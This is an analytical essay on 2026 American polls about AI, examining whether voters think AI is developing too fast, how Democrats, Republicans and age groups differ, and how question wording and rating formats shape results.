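A campaign group's poll isn't necessarily wrong, but the group chooses the questions, and it has a reason to prefer ones that get large majorities. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) announces its conclusion in its title. The institute, which polls the public on advanced AI in order to inform policymakers, surveyed 1,007 likely voters on June 10 and 11. Its full results, in AI Policy Institute's *AI Crosstabs* (2026), show how support for checking AI models varied with the question:

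- 59% supported government safety testing and 23% opposed it, after reading an argument for each side.
- 65% supported a formal safety review before release and 19% opposed it, also after reading both arguments.
- 69% wanted the government to focus more on safety review and 19% wanted it to focus more on "AI opportunity".

The institute deserves credit for printing the opposing arguments, which many pollsters leave out. But in the last question, the answer favoring safety review lists cyberattacks, bioweapons, nuclear attacks and threats to infrastructure as things the review would check for. The "opportunity" answer mentions only helping American companies develop AI quickly, and doesn't list benefits such as new medicines or higher wages. More evenly written answers might have produced a smaller majority, although the first question's result suggests there would still have been one. None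 of the three questions is directly about slowing AI down. A required review would delay some releases, but a voter could support it and still be happy with the speed of research.

The same is true of another result from Quinnipiac's September poll, in which 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed it. The question is tougher than most because it mentions a downside, but the 86% were supporting safety standards and accepting that a slowdown might follow, which is different from wanting a slowdown for its own sake.

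Some pollsters have used forced-choice questions, which make people pick one of the options given. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reports a Harris poll in which 77% wanted companies to take their time over AI and avoid errors, even if breakthroughs came later. The other 23% wanted companies to move quickly and accept some mistakes. The poll offered no middle answer, so people content with the current pace had to pick a side. The wording may also have favored the slower option, because most people would rather have almost anything done right than done with mistakes.

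In a Fox News poll in December 2025, about eight in ten voters favored careful development of AI, while about two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. Six weeks later, the same two research firms asked a new sample of voters about speed for another Fox poll, and only 59% said AI was moving too quickly. So roughly one voter in five seems to want AI developed carefully without thinking it is moving too fast now. Citing the 80% as evidence that the public wants a slowdown would wrongly count those voters as wanting one.

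### Did worry grow during 2026?

AP-NORC released no earlier figure for its question on speed, so the best evidence on whether opinion has changed comes from pollsters who have repeated other questions about AI with the same wording. Several of these series stop too soon to show any effect of September's news. The Annenberg Public Policy Center reports that it asked its main questions on AI in the winter and again in the summer, but the second round ended on July 19, seven weeks before Coxon resigned.

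Pew has the longest series. It asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. In December 2022, soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT, 38% were more concerned. By the summer of 2023 that share had jumped to 52%, and it has stayed close to that since, at 51% in 2024, 50% in 2025 and 52% in June 2026, according to Pew Research Center (2026). On this measure, the big rise in concern happened three years before the AP-NORC poll.

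Quinnipiac's polls show a later rise in concern. The share of adults who thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. Part of that increase came from people forming an opinion, as the share without one fell from 18% to 11%. But among those who gave an opinion, the share expecting more harm also rose, from 54% to 62%. The share who said they knew a great deal or a good amount about AI barely changed, from 47% to 45% (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). But the share who had used AI tools to research something they were curious about rose from 37% to 51%.

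The rise then stopped. In the Quinnipiac University poll released on September 30, 53% expected more harm than good, two points lower than in March, a change well within the margin of error. If the events of September had turned people against AI in general, that share should have risen at least somewhat.

Reuters and Ipsos have the best-timed series, because they asked the same question in August and again in mid-September, after Coxon's resignation, Amodei's essay and Trump's posts. The share who said AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% to 39%, the highest since they began asking in March, while 11% said the impact was positive. The margin of error is 3 points for each poll and about 4 points for the difference between them, so the 3-point rise could be chance. Most respondents had not missed the news, as 69% said they had followed stories about AI companies calling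 for slower development and more oversight. AP-NORC began its interviews four days later, so a similar share of its respondents had probably heard about those calls.

Gallup asks every year how much people trust businesses to use AI responsibly. In 2026, 27% said "a lot" or "some", down from 31% in 2025. Gallup (2026) calls this a slight decline and says trust is still somewhat higher than in 2023 and 2024.

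YouGov describes a much sharper change. Its article on the Economist poll of September 18–21 is titled *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). That poll asked about the risks of AI rather than its speed, and even among Democrats, the most worried group, only 53% called the risks very serious. Another YouGov article, *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, reports that concern about AI causing the end of humanity rose from 42% to 61% among liberals between 2023 and September 2026, but barely moved among conservatives. Because this comparison covers three years, it can't show how much of the change happened in 2026.

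YouGov's finding and the unchanged results from Quinnipiac and Pew could both be right. More than half the country already had a poor opinion of AI by the spring of 2026. Someone who in March expected AI to do more harm than good, and who then read in September that a safety researcher puts the chance of human extinction above 10%, would give Quinnipiac the same answer in both months. But they might well have started to call the risks "very serious", a change that YouGov's question can detect.

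AP-NORC's question on speed, like Quinnipiac's, doesn't measure how strongly people feel that AI is developing too fast. Someone who found the pace slightly too fast in the spring and terrifying by late September would have said "too fast" both times.

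## How Democrats and Republicans differ on speed

Among Democrats, 76% told AP-NORC that AI is developing too fast, compared with 54% of Republicans. Both groups include leaners. Neither Labow nor Ortutay and Sanders give a figure for the independents who are left, but the other numbers allow a rough estimate. If Democrats and Republicans each made up 40% of the sample after weighting, the figure for independents would be

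(64 − 0.4 × 76 − 0.4 × 54) / 0.2 = 60%

Other plausible party shares give results from the mid-50s to the mid-60s, so independents were probably closer to Republicans than to Democrats.

The gap between the parties is 22 points, and chance affects both ends of it. AP-NORC gives a margin of error of 4.3 points for Democrats and 4.7 for Republicans, which makes the margin on the difference

√(4.3² + 4.7²) = 6.4 points

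The true gap could be anywhere from about 16 to 28 points. If the two parties agreed, a gap of at least 22 points would occur by chance in fewer than one poll in a billion.

### Is the worry bipartisan?

The poll is much weaker evidence that most Republicans think AI is developing too fast than that they differ from Democrats. With a margin of error of 4.7 points, the true figure for Republicans could be as low as 49%. If exactly half of them thought so, about one poll in 20 would still give a result of 54% or more. Most Republicans probably do think so, but this poll alone can't quite establish it. Ortutay and Sanders were rightly cautious in writing that "only about half of Republicans share that worry".

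"Too fast" was the most common answer in both parties, so in that sense worries about AI "cross party lines", as the same AP story says. But Democrats said "too fast" by about three to one, while Republicans were split almost evenly, with at least half saying "too fast" and the rest giving other answers.

An earlier poll found no gap between the parties. In an AI Policy Institute survey that Time reported on while Joe Biden was president, 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred a careful, controlled approach to AI over moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. The question described the careful approach as a way to keep dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries, a goal hardly anyone in either party would oppose. AP-NORC's question included no such reason, so the parties had more room to disagree.

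### Is the gap new?

The gap existed before September, but it seems to have been smaller. In January, Fox News found that Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say the use of AI was moving too quickly.

In the Economist poll that ended on June 1, YouGov found that 71% of Democrats, 66% of Republicans and 59% of independents said AI was advancing too quickly. The low figure for independents is misleading, since 22% of them chose neither "too quickly" nor "about the right pace", and most of those were probably unsure. Among people who picked one of those two answers, 78% of Democrats, 76% of independents and 70% of Republicans said "too quickly". The gap between the parties was between five and eight points, depending on how unsure respondents are treated.

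By late September the gap had grown by at least 14 points, to 22. If YouGov interviewed about 500 people from each party, the margin of error on that growth is roughly 11 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. Nearly all the change was among Republicans, whose figure fell by at least 12 points. The Democrats' figure stayed about the same, excluding people who were unsure.

Some of that movement may come from AP-NORC's phrase "in the U.S.", though, because Republicans care more than Democrats about competing with China.

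The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked nearly the same people three questions about AI, none of them about speed, in February–March and again in June–July. It asked whether government regulation of AI has so far been too weak, too heavy or about right, whether AI's impact on the US over the next ten years will be positive or negative, and whether people support or oppose new data centers in their area.

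| Answer | Democrats, Feb–Mar | Republicans, Feb–Mar | Gap | Democrats, Jun–Jul | Republicans, Jun–Jul | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 77% | 53% | 24 | 80% | 58% | 22 |
| AI's impact on the US will be negative | 45% | 38% | 7 | 41% | 36% | 5 |
| Oppose new data centers in their area | 57% | 39% | 18 | 69% | 54% | 15 |

The margin of error on each of these gaps is about 7.5 points, if the survey's design effect is the same within each party. The parties therefore clearly disagreed about regulation and data centers, but the difference in how they expected AI to affect the country could be due to chance. None of the three gaps grew between the two rounds. If something pushed the parties apart on AI in 2026, it either happened after the second round ended on July 19 or affected opinions on speed but not on the other three questions.

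Annenberg's figures for independents depend on who is counted as independent. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's first report on the February–March survey counted 115 independents, 72% of whom said the government had done too little. Its later report added people who gave no party, which raised the group to 162, and the figure for the same survey fell to 61%. The figures for Democrats and Republicans did not change.

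Democrats now worry more about AI than Republicans do, but Republicans were the more concerned party in Pew Research Center's surveys in 2021 and for a few years afterwards. The share of Democrats who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023 and 51% in June 2025. Among Republicans it fell by nine points between 2023 and 2025, which left the two parties about level. Republicans were roughly 13 points ahead on Pew's question in 2023 and 22 points behind on AP-NORC's in 2026. The questions are different, but a difference in wording is unlikely to reverse which party worries more.

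### Following party leaders

The parties may differ because people take their opinions on AI from politicians they already support. Most people have a view on Donald Trump but no settled view on how fast a technology should develop. When he calls the fear of AI a hoax and says that slowing down would help China, a Republican who hasn't thought much about the pace of AI development may decide that it is fine.

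The timing fits, since Trump's posts came between YouGov's May poll and AP-NORC's interviews, and the Republican figure was lower in the AP-NORC poll. Other Republicans backed him. *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson rejected calls on September 13 for an emergency moratorium and said the labs could slow down without Congress.

However, Trump's position wasn't new. Basu writes that Trump had favored building AI faster and regulating it less since the first day of his term, so Republicans could have followed him just as easily in May. They may not have noticed his position until September, when AI was in the news every day.

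Republicans were also hearing the opposite from other politicians in their party. Mike Rogers, a Trump ally and the party's Senate nominee in Michigan, said that Amodei's essay had convinced him "we must slow down development" so that government could catch up. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri was investigating AI's "existential risk", the risk that it could wipe out humanity. Senator John Thune of South Dakota was working with a Democrat, Amy Klobuchar, on a bill that would make companies test for catastrophic risks and report them. Two weeks after the president mocked the idea, 54% of Republicans said "too fast", so his influence on this question seems to have limits.

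Democratic leaders pushed their voters harder toward worry but agreed less on what to do. According to Basu, House Minority Leader Hakeem Jeffries called his members together to debate a response, and former President Barack Obama privately urged the party to make AI a top priority. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sides with the Democrats, and Representative Greg Casar wanted to ban superintelligence, with up to 20 years in prison for violators. None of this seems to have changed Democratic voters' views on speed much, perhaps because in May about three-quarters of those with an opinion already thought AI was moving too fast.

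### Who is president

People may also judge a technology partly by who is running the country while it develops. Democrats might say AI is moving too fast because they don't trust a Republican administration to deal with the consequences, even if they have never heard what Trump thinks about AI.

Pew's past results on the question about concern are the best evidence for this. Republicans were more concerned than Democrats while Biden was president, but within five months of Trump's return they no longer were. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports a similar reversal in February 2026 in skepticism about whether the US government can regulate AI effectively.

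Mahoning Matters (2025), a local news site in Ohio, reports that in another Pew survey 54% of Republicans but only 36% of Democrats had at least some trust in the US to regulate AI. But 54% of Democrats took a positive view of the European Union's ability to regulate AI, while 52% of Republicans took a negative one. Many Democrats evidently distrust the current American government on AI rather than governments in general, though some may simply prefer European rules.

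The Annenberg Public Policy Center more directly tested the effect of naming politicians by asking whether Kamala Harris would have done a better or worse job than Trump at various things if she were president. On regulating AI, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said she would have done better. This 65-point gap came from the same survey in which the parties were only seven points apart on whether AI would be bad for the country. People with nearly the same expectations of AI can give opposite answers when they are thinking about Trump.

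This could matter for AP-NORC's result because its September interview also asked whether people approved of Trump, and AP-NORC lists those questions near the start. If respondents answered them before the AI questions, some will have had the president in mind when asked about speed.

But the president's party can't fully explain Democrats' concern. In Pew's figures, that concern rose most, by 15 points, between 2021 and 2023, when a Democrat was president. ChatGPT came out in that period, and Democrats may have reacted to the technology itself.

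### Views on regulation

Democrats are also generally more willing than Republicans to have the government regulate business. If people take "too fast" to imply that someone should intervene, Republicans who dislike regulation might avoid that answer even when the pace bothers them. The 22-point gap on speed is the same size as the gap Annenberg found on regulation in the summer, and much larger than the gap on AI's overall impact.

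That match could easily be a coincidence. The gap on regulation was already 24 points in February–March, so if views on regulation determined people's answers about speed, YouGov should have found a large gap on speed in May too. Views on regulation also don't easily explain why Republicans, who have been suspicious of regulation for decades, were the more worried party in 2023.

Few Republicans oppose regulating AI, either. In Annenberg's summer survey, only 9% of Republicans said the government had done too much, about the same as Democrats (8%). The main difference was that 31% of Republicans thought it had done about the right amount, compared with 12% of Democrats. That answer could reflect a preference for light regulation or approval of the current administration.

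Differences in AI use don't explain the gap. In the same survey, 20% of Democrats and 19% of Republicans said they had not used AI in the past month, and the shares who used it almost every day were also nearly identical.

### The split among Republicans

Republican voters are divided on speed partly because conservative activists and donors are. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) separates a "Tech Right" from "MAGA Populists" (after Trump's slogan, "Make America Great Again"). The Tech Right, whose backers include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, believes that AI will bring abundance and that regulation protects the biggest companies and helps China. The populists are suspicious of the technology companies and of what AI will do to workers. *How AI Is Splitting the Right* (Nicastro, 2026), published in The American Conservative, a magazine long critical of big business,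 shows that the argument was under way before September.

On September 9, the day after Coxon resigned, the two sides debated in Dallas. In *AI loses a Dallas debate*, Smith (2026) reports that Joe Allen, a critic of AI, argued against the technology investor Joe Lonsdale before a "hard-right crowd". Allen called data centers an incubator for "algorithmic immigrants" that had "already broken out and invaded other companies", linking the July attack on Hugging Face to immigration, an issue his audience already cared about. A week later, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon was calling for more oversight of AI alongside Bernie Sanders (Hale, 2026, *Senator Bernie Sanders and Trump ally Steve Bannon unite*).

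Voters are split along different lines. *Poll: Job losses, China threats split GOP* (2026), a news story reposted on a blog in May, reports that people who voted for Trump in 2024 were evenly divided on AI, with 42% saying the benefits outweigh the risks and 42% the reverse. Among those outside the MAGA movement, 51% thought AI would eliminate more jobs than it creates, compared with 42% of MAGA voters. Bannon and Allen speak for the populist side of the movement, yet MAGA voters seem less worried about jobs than other Trump voters, perhaps because they trust Trump more than they trust his critics on the right.

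If so, that is some evidence that Republicans take their views on AI from Trump. But MAGA voters may have liked both Trump and new technology to begin with, or the two groups may differ in age or occupation.

### What would tell the explanations apart

The AP-NORC poll can't show which of these explanations is right. Republicans following Trump, Democrats distrusting him and a long-standing disagreement about regulation would each produce a gap in the same direction, and a single round of interviews can't show who changed their mind or when.

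The figures could have moved without anyone changing their mind about AI. Trump's approval in AP-NORC's polls fell from 37% in June to 31% in September. If some Republicans who were unhappy with him stopped calling themselves Republicans over the summer, those who remained would have been more loyal to him and probably more relaxed about AI. AP-NORC could check this by breaking down the answers on speed by 2024 vote, which it already uses to weight its polls.

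An experiment would be the best test of whether people follow their leaders. A pollster could tell a random half of the sample that Trump opposes slowing down AI, and tell the other half nothing. If Republicans in the first half were less likely to say "too fast", Trump's position would be the reason. Another random group could hear that Mike Rogers wants a slowdown. A further group could get the question without the words "in the U.S.", which would show how much of the growth since May came from the wording.

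To test whether views on regulation explain the gap between the parties, the pollster would need to ask about other industries, such as banks or drug companies. If Democrats and Republicans who agree on regulating banks also gave the same answers on the speed of AI, the gap would have little to do with AI itself.

The effect of who is president is the hardest to test because it requires a change of president. Pew's series already covers one such change, in January 2025. If a Democrat wins in 2028 and Republicans become the more worried party again, it will be hard to argue that the gap was ever mainly about regulation.

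## How younger and older adults differ

Ortutay and Sanders wrote in the AP story on the poll that people under 30 "express higher levels of concern" than people aged 60 or older. Neither they nor Labow gave percentages for either age group. Their sentence about age follows a comparison of Democrats and Republicans on speed, so it probably means that more young people said AI is developing too fast, but it could refer to another question. If it is about speed, the result is surprising, because other 2026 polls found that older people were at least as likely as young people to say "too fast".

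### The margin of error for an age group

Age groups, like the party groups, are smaller than the whole sample and so have wider margins of error. AP-NORC's *Young adults are leading the way in AI adoption* (2025) reports a margin of 3.6 points for all 1,437 adults surveyed in July 2025. For the 386 respondents aged 18 to 29, the margin was 6.6 points, even though AP-NORC had interviewed extra young people so that it could report on them separately.

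Labow doesn't mention any extra interviews with young people in September 2026. If a fifth of the 2,140 respondents were under 30, which is roughly their share of the adult population, there were about 430 of them. With the poll's overall design effect of 1.9, their margin would be

1.96 × √(0.25 × 1.9 / 430) = 0.065, or 6.5 points

The same calculation for people aged 60 or older, who make up about three in ten adults, gives a margin of error of 5.3 points. The margin on the difference between the two groups would then be about 8 points. So if Ortutay and Sanders mentioned only differences too large to be chance, young people were probably at least 8 points more likely to be worried.

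### Heavy users who worry

Young adults use AI more than older people. NORC asked adults about their AI use three times in 2025, surveying 1,245 on April 4–6, 1,121 on August 22–24 and 1,090 on November 7–9. The share of adults under 30 who used AI at least occasionally in their personal lives rose from 54% in April to 70% in August and 73% in November. Among people aged 60 or older, it rose from 36% to 44% and then 50%.

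People who use AI a lot tend to be more hopeful about it. In November, 66% of daily users told NORC that AI would make American society better over the next 20 years, compared with 19% of people who never used it. Young adults should therefore be more hopeful than everyone else.

At the end of 2025 their views were about what their use would predict. NORC's figures imply that about 48% of users and 65% of non-users thought AI would make society worse. If young users had the same views as other users, the share of under-30s who expected a worse society would be

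0.73 × 48 + 0.27 × 65 = 53%

The actual figure was 52%. The close match is partly luck, since NORC can have interviewed only about 200 people under 30 that month. Still, there was no sign then that young people were unusually pessimistic for how much they used AI.

*How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) breaks down the results of Pew's survey of 5,119 respondents, conducted February 17–23, 2026. Adults under 30 were more likely than those 65 and older to use chatbots (66% against 23%). But they were also more likely to expect AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years (48% against 35%) and on themselves (37% against 28%).

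The 13-point gap on society exists partly because 21% of the oldest group were not sure, compared with 8% of young adults. Excluding people who were not sure, the figures are 52% for young adults and 44% for the oldest group, a gap of eight points.

In the same survey, 34% of people aged 30 to 49 used chatbots daily, slightly more than the 31% of people under 30, but only 39% of the older group expected AI to be bad for society. The amount people use AI therefore doesn't explain why the youngest adults are more negative.

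Answers to Pew's question about concern and excitement show how recently young people's views changed. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports results from a survey of 3,488 adults between June 22 and 28, and from earlier years. The table shows the share of each age group who were more concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life.

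| Year | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and older |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 31% | 34% | 41% | 43% |
| 2022 | 29% | 34% | 43% | 45% |
| 2023 | 42% | 48% | 59% | 61% |
| 2024 | 39% | 47% | 56% | 59% |
| 2025 | 47% | 48% | 52% | 56% |
| 2026 | 55% | 51% | 47% | 59% |

Young adults were 20 points less concerned than the oldest group in 2024, but only four points less concerned in 2026. People aged 50 to 64 became less concerned relative to the oldest group and are now the least concerned of any age group.

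This still differs from the result AP described. AP's older group starts at 60, and about three-quarters of its members are 65 or older. If those aged 60 to 64 answered like the rest of the 50–64 group, about 56% of people 60 and older were more concerned than excited in June, almost the same as the 55% of young adults.

Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports a clear age gap on a different question. Among adults under 30, 47% thought AI does more harm than good, compared with 39% of all adults. The share of young adults who thought so was 36% a year earlier and 27% in 2024.

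### Polls in which young people worry less

In polls, young adults are usually less worried than older adults about the speed of AI development. In the Economist poll of May 9–11, YouGov found that 64% of adults under 30 said AI was moving too fast, compared with 79% of those 65 and older. A third of adults under 30 said the pace was about right, more than in any other age group. YouGov found the same pattern in the poll that ended on June 1, in which 28% of adults under 45 were content with the pace, compared with 18% of older adults. Fox News also found in January that voters 65 and older were more likely than those under 30 to say "too fast".

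Young adults were more hopeful in other ways too. In the June 1 poll, 45% of adults under 45 expected AI to affect their own lives positively and 32% negatively. Among people 45 and older, 31% expected a positive effect and 38% a negative one. Another Fox News poll found that 69% of voters under 30 thought regulating AI was urgent, compared with 84% of those 65 and older.

The evidence is mixed on whether younger or older adults are more likely to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. CBS News (2026) surveyed 2,064 adults between May 13 and 15 and found that most people of all ages expected a reduction, "although younger people relatively less so". But in Quinnipiac's March poll, the youngest adults were the most likely to expect one. The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less* reports that 81% of Generation Z (people born between 1997 and 2008, by Quinnipiac's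 definition) expected a reduction, compared with 66% of baby boomers.

### Wording, timing or small groups

Sampling error in small groups explains little of the disagreement about speed. YouGov's 15-point gap in early May is larger than its margin of error, which is roughly 11 points if the two groups made up their usual shares of the sample. Fox's result points in the same direction.

Much of the conflict comes from comparing questions about different subjects. In YouGov's early May poll, adults under 30 were also the age group most worried about their own families' jobs, at 60%. The same people answered the questions on speed and jobs in the same interview, so timing and sampling can't explain why the answers differ. Someone can worry about finding work and still think AI is developing at a reasonable speed.

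The answer options also affect the age gap. Gottfried and colleagues found almost no gap on speed in Pew's February poll, with between 61% and 65% of every age group saying AI was advancing too quickly. But Pew offered "not sure" as an answer, and YouGov's early May poll did not. Suppose 63% of both the youngest and the oldest adults told Pew "too quickly", and that 8% of the youngest and 21% of the oldest were unsure about speed, the same shares as were unsure about AI's effect on society. Then among those with an opinion, 68% of the youngest (63/92) and 80% of the oldest (63/79) would have said "too quickly", close to YouGov's 64% and 79%.

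How the young differ from older people on jobs depends partly on which older group they are compared with. McClain and Park report that 73% of adults under 30 expected AI to lead to fewer jobs, almost the same as people aged 30 to 64 but ten points more than people 65 and older. In Gallup's survey, the figure was 75% for the young and 84% for people aged 45 to 59. CBS doesn't give percentages by age in the text of its report, so its difference may be small. None of this explains the gap in Quinnipiac's poll, where the figure was 81% for the young and 67% for Generation X, the middle-aged group.

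The AP-NORC result is harder to explain. Like YouGov's early May question, AP-NORC's apparently had no "don't know" option, so older people should have been the more worried group. If young people were more worried by 8 points, the gap had moved by 23 points in four months, which is unlikely to happen by chance alone. Young people's concern had been growing fast before September, and the resignations and warnings that month may have increased it further, but it would be unusual for the news to affect one age group so much more than another. The sentence in the AP story may instead refer to something other than speed. AP-NORC could settle this by publishing the percentages by age.

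### Why young people's concern has grown

Jobs are the most obvious reason. Companies often give beginners routine writing, research and coding, which AI can now do, so people looking for a first job have more to lose than people with long experience. Young adults' expectations about jobs also worsened at about the same time as their general view of AI. The share expecting fewer jobs rose by 12 points between 2024 and 2026 in Pew's surveys, and by 13 points in one year in Gallup's. Semafor's *AI skepticism grows among US youth* quotes Vaishali Hireraddi, a 23-year-old graduate student in California who had applied for 500 jobs and asked, "What am I doing with my life?" Believing that AI has reduced hiring is enough to cause her fear, whether or not it has.

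People in their thirties and forties are just as likely as young adults to expect fewer jobs, yet their concern about AI has hardly risen since 2023. Young adults' concern may have risen more because they expect to lose out themselves. Income may also explain part of the difference, since young adults tend to earn less. In YouGov's early May poll, 56% of people with family incomes under $50,000 were worried about the jobs they rely on, compared with 47% of people with higher incomes.

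Experience with AI at school and work may matter too. In a poll from April 2026, 58% of people aged 18 to 34 said college students were more likely to use AI to avoid learning than to help them learn, compared with 47% of all adults (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). Young people were also more likely to see harm to themselves. In Pew's February survey, 20% of adults under 30 said chatbots hurt their own creativity. Among chatbot users, the share was about three in ten for adults under 30 and about one in ten for those aged 65 and older.

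This can be true even though NORC found that frequent users are more hopeful. People who like AI choose to use it more, so frequent users would be more hopeful even if using it changed nobody's mind. But a student whose classmates all use a chatbot, or an employee whose manager expects it, may use one every day without liking it. If more young people now use AI for reasons like these, their use and their worry can rise together.

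Familiarity with AI is a weak explanation by itself, because people have used it to account for opposite results. CBS suggested that young people were less likely to expect job losses because they know AI better. In another poll, young people were more likely to expect job losses, and Tamilla Triantoro, a professor of business analytics at Quinnipiac, said of that result that "AI fluency and optimism here are moving in opposite directions".

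Party leanings can explain only a small part of any gap. Young adults are more likely than older ones to be Democrats, and the gap between the parties on speed was 22 points. Suppose the under-30 group had 10 points more Democrats and 10 points fewer Republicans than the over-60 group. If age made no difference within each party, the gap between the age groups would be

0.10 × 22 = 2.2 points

Even if the difference in party were twice as large, it would produce a gap of only 4.4 points, too small for the poll to detect. Young people also leaned Democratic in 2021, when they were the least concerned age group in Pew's survey.

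Young people may also be unhappy about much more than AI. Axios' *Youth poll* (2026), whose full headline includes the phrase "thumbs down on everything", surveyed 1,075 people aged 18 to 34 between July 29 and August 4. Only 47% had a positive or neutral view of capitalism. People with a negative view of capitalism are unlikely to trust large companies with a powerful new technology. Gallup found that the share of adults under 30 with no trust at all in businesses to use AI responsibly rose from 29% to 41% in a year.

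YouGov's results don't fit the explanation of general gloom, however. In early May, 33% of adults under 30 were optimistic about AI's long-term effects on society, the highest share of any age group, although more adults under 30 were pessimistic than optimistic. AP-NORC could test this explanation with its existing data, because it also asked the same respondents whether the country was heading in the right direction. If younger and older adults who gave the same answer to that question also agreed about AI, the age gap would mostly reflect their general mood.

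Jobs and experience have both changed quickly for young people since 2024, so together they explain the recent change better than party or mood does. They explain worry about AI's effects much better than they explain an age gap in views on the speed of its development.

### Age or generation

Even a large, precisely measured age gap in one poll could have two explanations. Young people might worry because of their stage of life, since they are starting careers and have decades ahead of them. Or they might worry because of when they were born, for instance because they grew up with social media and have come to distrust technology companies. Everyone who is 25 in a 2026 poll was born in 2000 or 2001, so there is no way to separate the effect of age from the effect of generation using that poll alone.

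Repeated surveys help somewhat. The under-30 group in Pew's series changes every year, as some people turn 30 and others turn 18, so its concern could have risen without anyone changing their mind. The best starting point for checking this is December 2022, because the question in 2021 included an explanation of AI that Pew later dropped, according to Pew Research Center (2026). Between then and June 2026, about 29% of the group was replaced. If the other 71% had stayed as concerned as the group was in 2022, and every single newcomer was more concerned than excited, the total would be

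0.71 × 29 + 0.29 × 100 = 50%

Pew found 55%, and the people who became adults after 2022 can't all have been more concerned. Many people who were already adults in 2022 must therefore have changed their minds.

That shows that something happened in those years, but not why it affected young adults most. The two explanations lead to different predictions for the 2030s. If the reason is stage of life, people who are 25 now should become less worried as they settle into careers, and the next group of 25-year-olds should be as worried as they were. If the reason is generation, today's 25-year-olds should still be unusually worried at 35. Even this comparison could be misleading, because AI will have changed by then, and 35-year-olds might be less worried only because it turned out to be less harmful than people feared.

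## What people want the government to put first

Democrats and Republicans were 22 points apart on whether AI is developing too fast, but they largely agreed on how important it is for the government to keep AI under human control. About eight in ten adults called this extremely or very important, and about as many said the same of protecting US workers. AP-NORC asked about six aims in all. The table's rounded totals come from Ortutay and Sanders, and its party differences come from their story and from Labow.

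| Aim | Share calling it extremely or very important | Parties |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping AI under human control | About 8 in 10 | Similar |
| Protecting US workers | About 8 in 10 | Similar |
| Minimizing environmental harm | Most | Democrats higher |
| Growing the US economy | Most | Republicans higher |
| Promoting technological innovation | About half | Similar |
| Competing with countries such as China | Slightly fewer than for innovation | Republicans higher |

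Labow lists only the environment and competition as aims on which the parties differ. Ortutay and Sanders also list the economy, so the party gap on the economy may be the smallest of the three.

The parties' "similar" support for human control could still differ by a few points. For results near 80%, the margins of error that AP-NORC gives for each party imply a margin of about 5 points on the difference between them, so the poll could not detect a gap that small. A gap as large as the one on speed would have been obvious.

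Republicans didn't rate control of AI lower, which makes it less likely that they are more relaxed about the pace of development because they care less about control. They may think that control is in less danger, or trust the people currently in charge of it.

The similar ratings for innovation are more surprising, since the Republican coalition includes the technology investors who want AI built quickly. Republicans rated competition with China higher than Democrats did, but not innovation, so their extra interest in competing seems to be about China rather than the technology.

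### What a rating question can show

AP-NORC had people rate each aim separately. It probably presented the list much as it usually does, as in its survey for State of the Facts, which asked how closely people follow various topics. In that survey, AP-NORC put the items in random order so that none gained from always coming first. People chose from five answers, from "extremely" to "not at all", and AP-NORC added the top two together for its main figure.

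A rating question is useful for finding out whether people care about something at all. It also works well for comparing items, because the same people rate every item on the same scale in the same interview. These comparisons avoid the differences between polls that make the results on speed so hard to compare.

The 30-point difference between control and innovation is also far too large to be chance. Its margin of error depends on how many people rated one aim highly but not the other. If 80% rated control highly and 50% rated innovation highly, the margin is widest when 50% rated only control highly and 20% rated only innovation highly. With the poll's design effect of 1.9, it would be

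1.96 × √(1.9 × (0.50 + 0.20 − 0.30²) / 2,140) = 0.046, or 4.6 points

The order of the bottom two aims is much less certain. If innovation led competition with China by only two or three points, another sample could easily have reversed their order.

The weakness of a rating question is that a high rating costs nothing. Someone who has just said that protecting workers is extremely important can say the same about growing the economy, and never has to consider what happens when a company wants to replace its workers with AI. Many respondents evidently did rate several aims highly. Taking "most" to mean only just over half, and 45% for China, the six shares add up to at least

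80 + 80 + 50 + 50 + 50 + 45 = 355

That means the average respondent called at least three and a half of the six aims extremely or very important. Since 80% of adults gave that rating to control and 80% gave it to workers, at least 60% must have given it to both.

Asking people to rate each goal separately can fail to show which one they would put first. In an invented example, a pollster interviews 100 people in each of two towns, and all of them rate both keeping AI under human control and promoting innovation as very important. The result in both towns is a tie at 100%. But when the pollster asks which goal should come first, 95 people in one town choose control, and 95 in the other choose innovation.

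The real ratings aren't tied, so they give some information about what people would choose, but less than the 30-point difference might imply. Between 30% and 50% of adults rated control highly and innovation lower, while at most 20% did the reverse. The remaining 30% to 70% rated both highly or neither highly, and the published totals don't show which they prefer. The share of adults who would put control first could be as low as 30% if everyone in that group would choose innovation, or as high as 100% if they would all choose control.

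AP-NORC could narrow that range using the answers it already has. Adding "extremely" and "very" together hides the preference of a person who called control extremely important and innovation very important. AP-NORC could instead count how many people rated control higher, how many rated innovation higher and how many rated both the same. Only the last group's preferences would still be in doubt, and a pollster would need to ask those people to choose between the two.

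### When people have to choose

A survey from the same month offered one. *Trump and AI* is a single page of results from 1,007 likely voters, who answered online on September 15 and 16, about a week before AP-NORC began its interviews. In *Trump and AI* (2026), voters said which they prioritize most when it comes to AI:

| Answer | All likely voters | Democrats | Republicans | Independents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
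| Safety | 76% | 80% | 73% | 77% |
| Innovation | 12% | 10% | 18% | 10% |
| Not sure | 11% | 11% | 10% | 14% |

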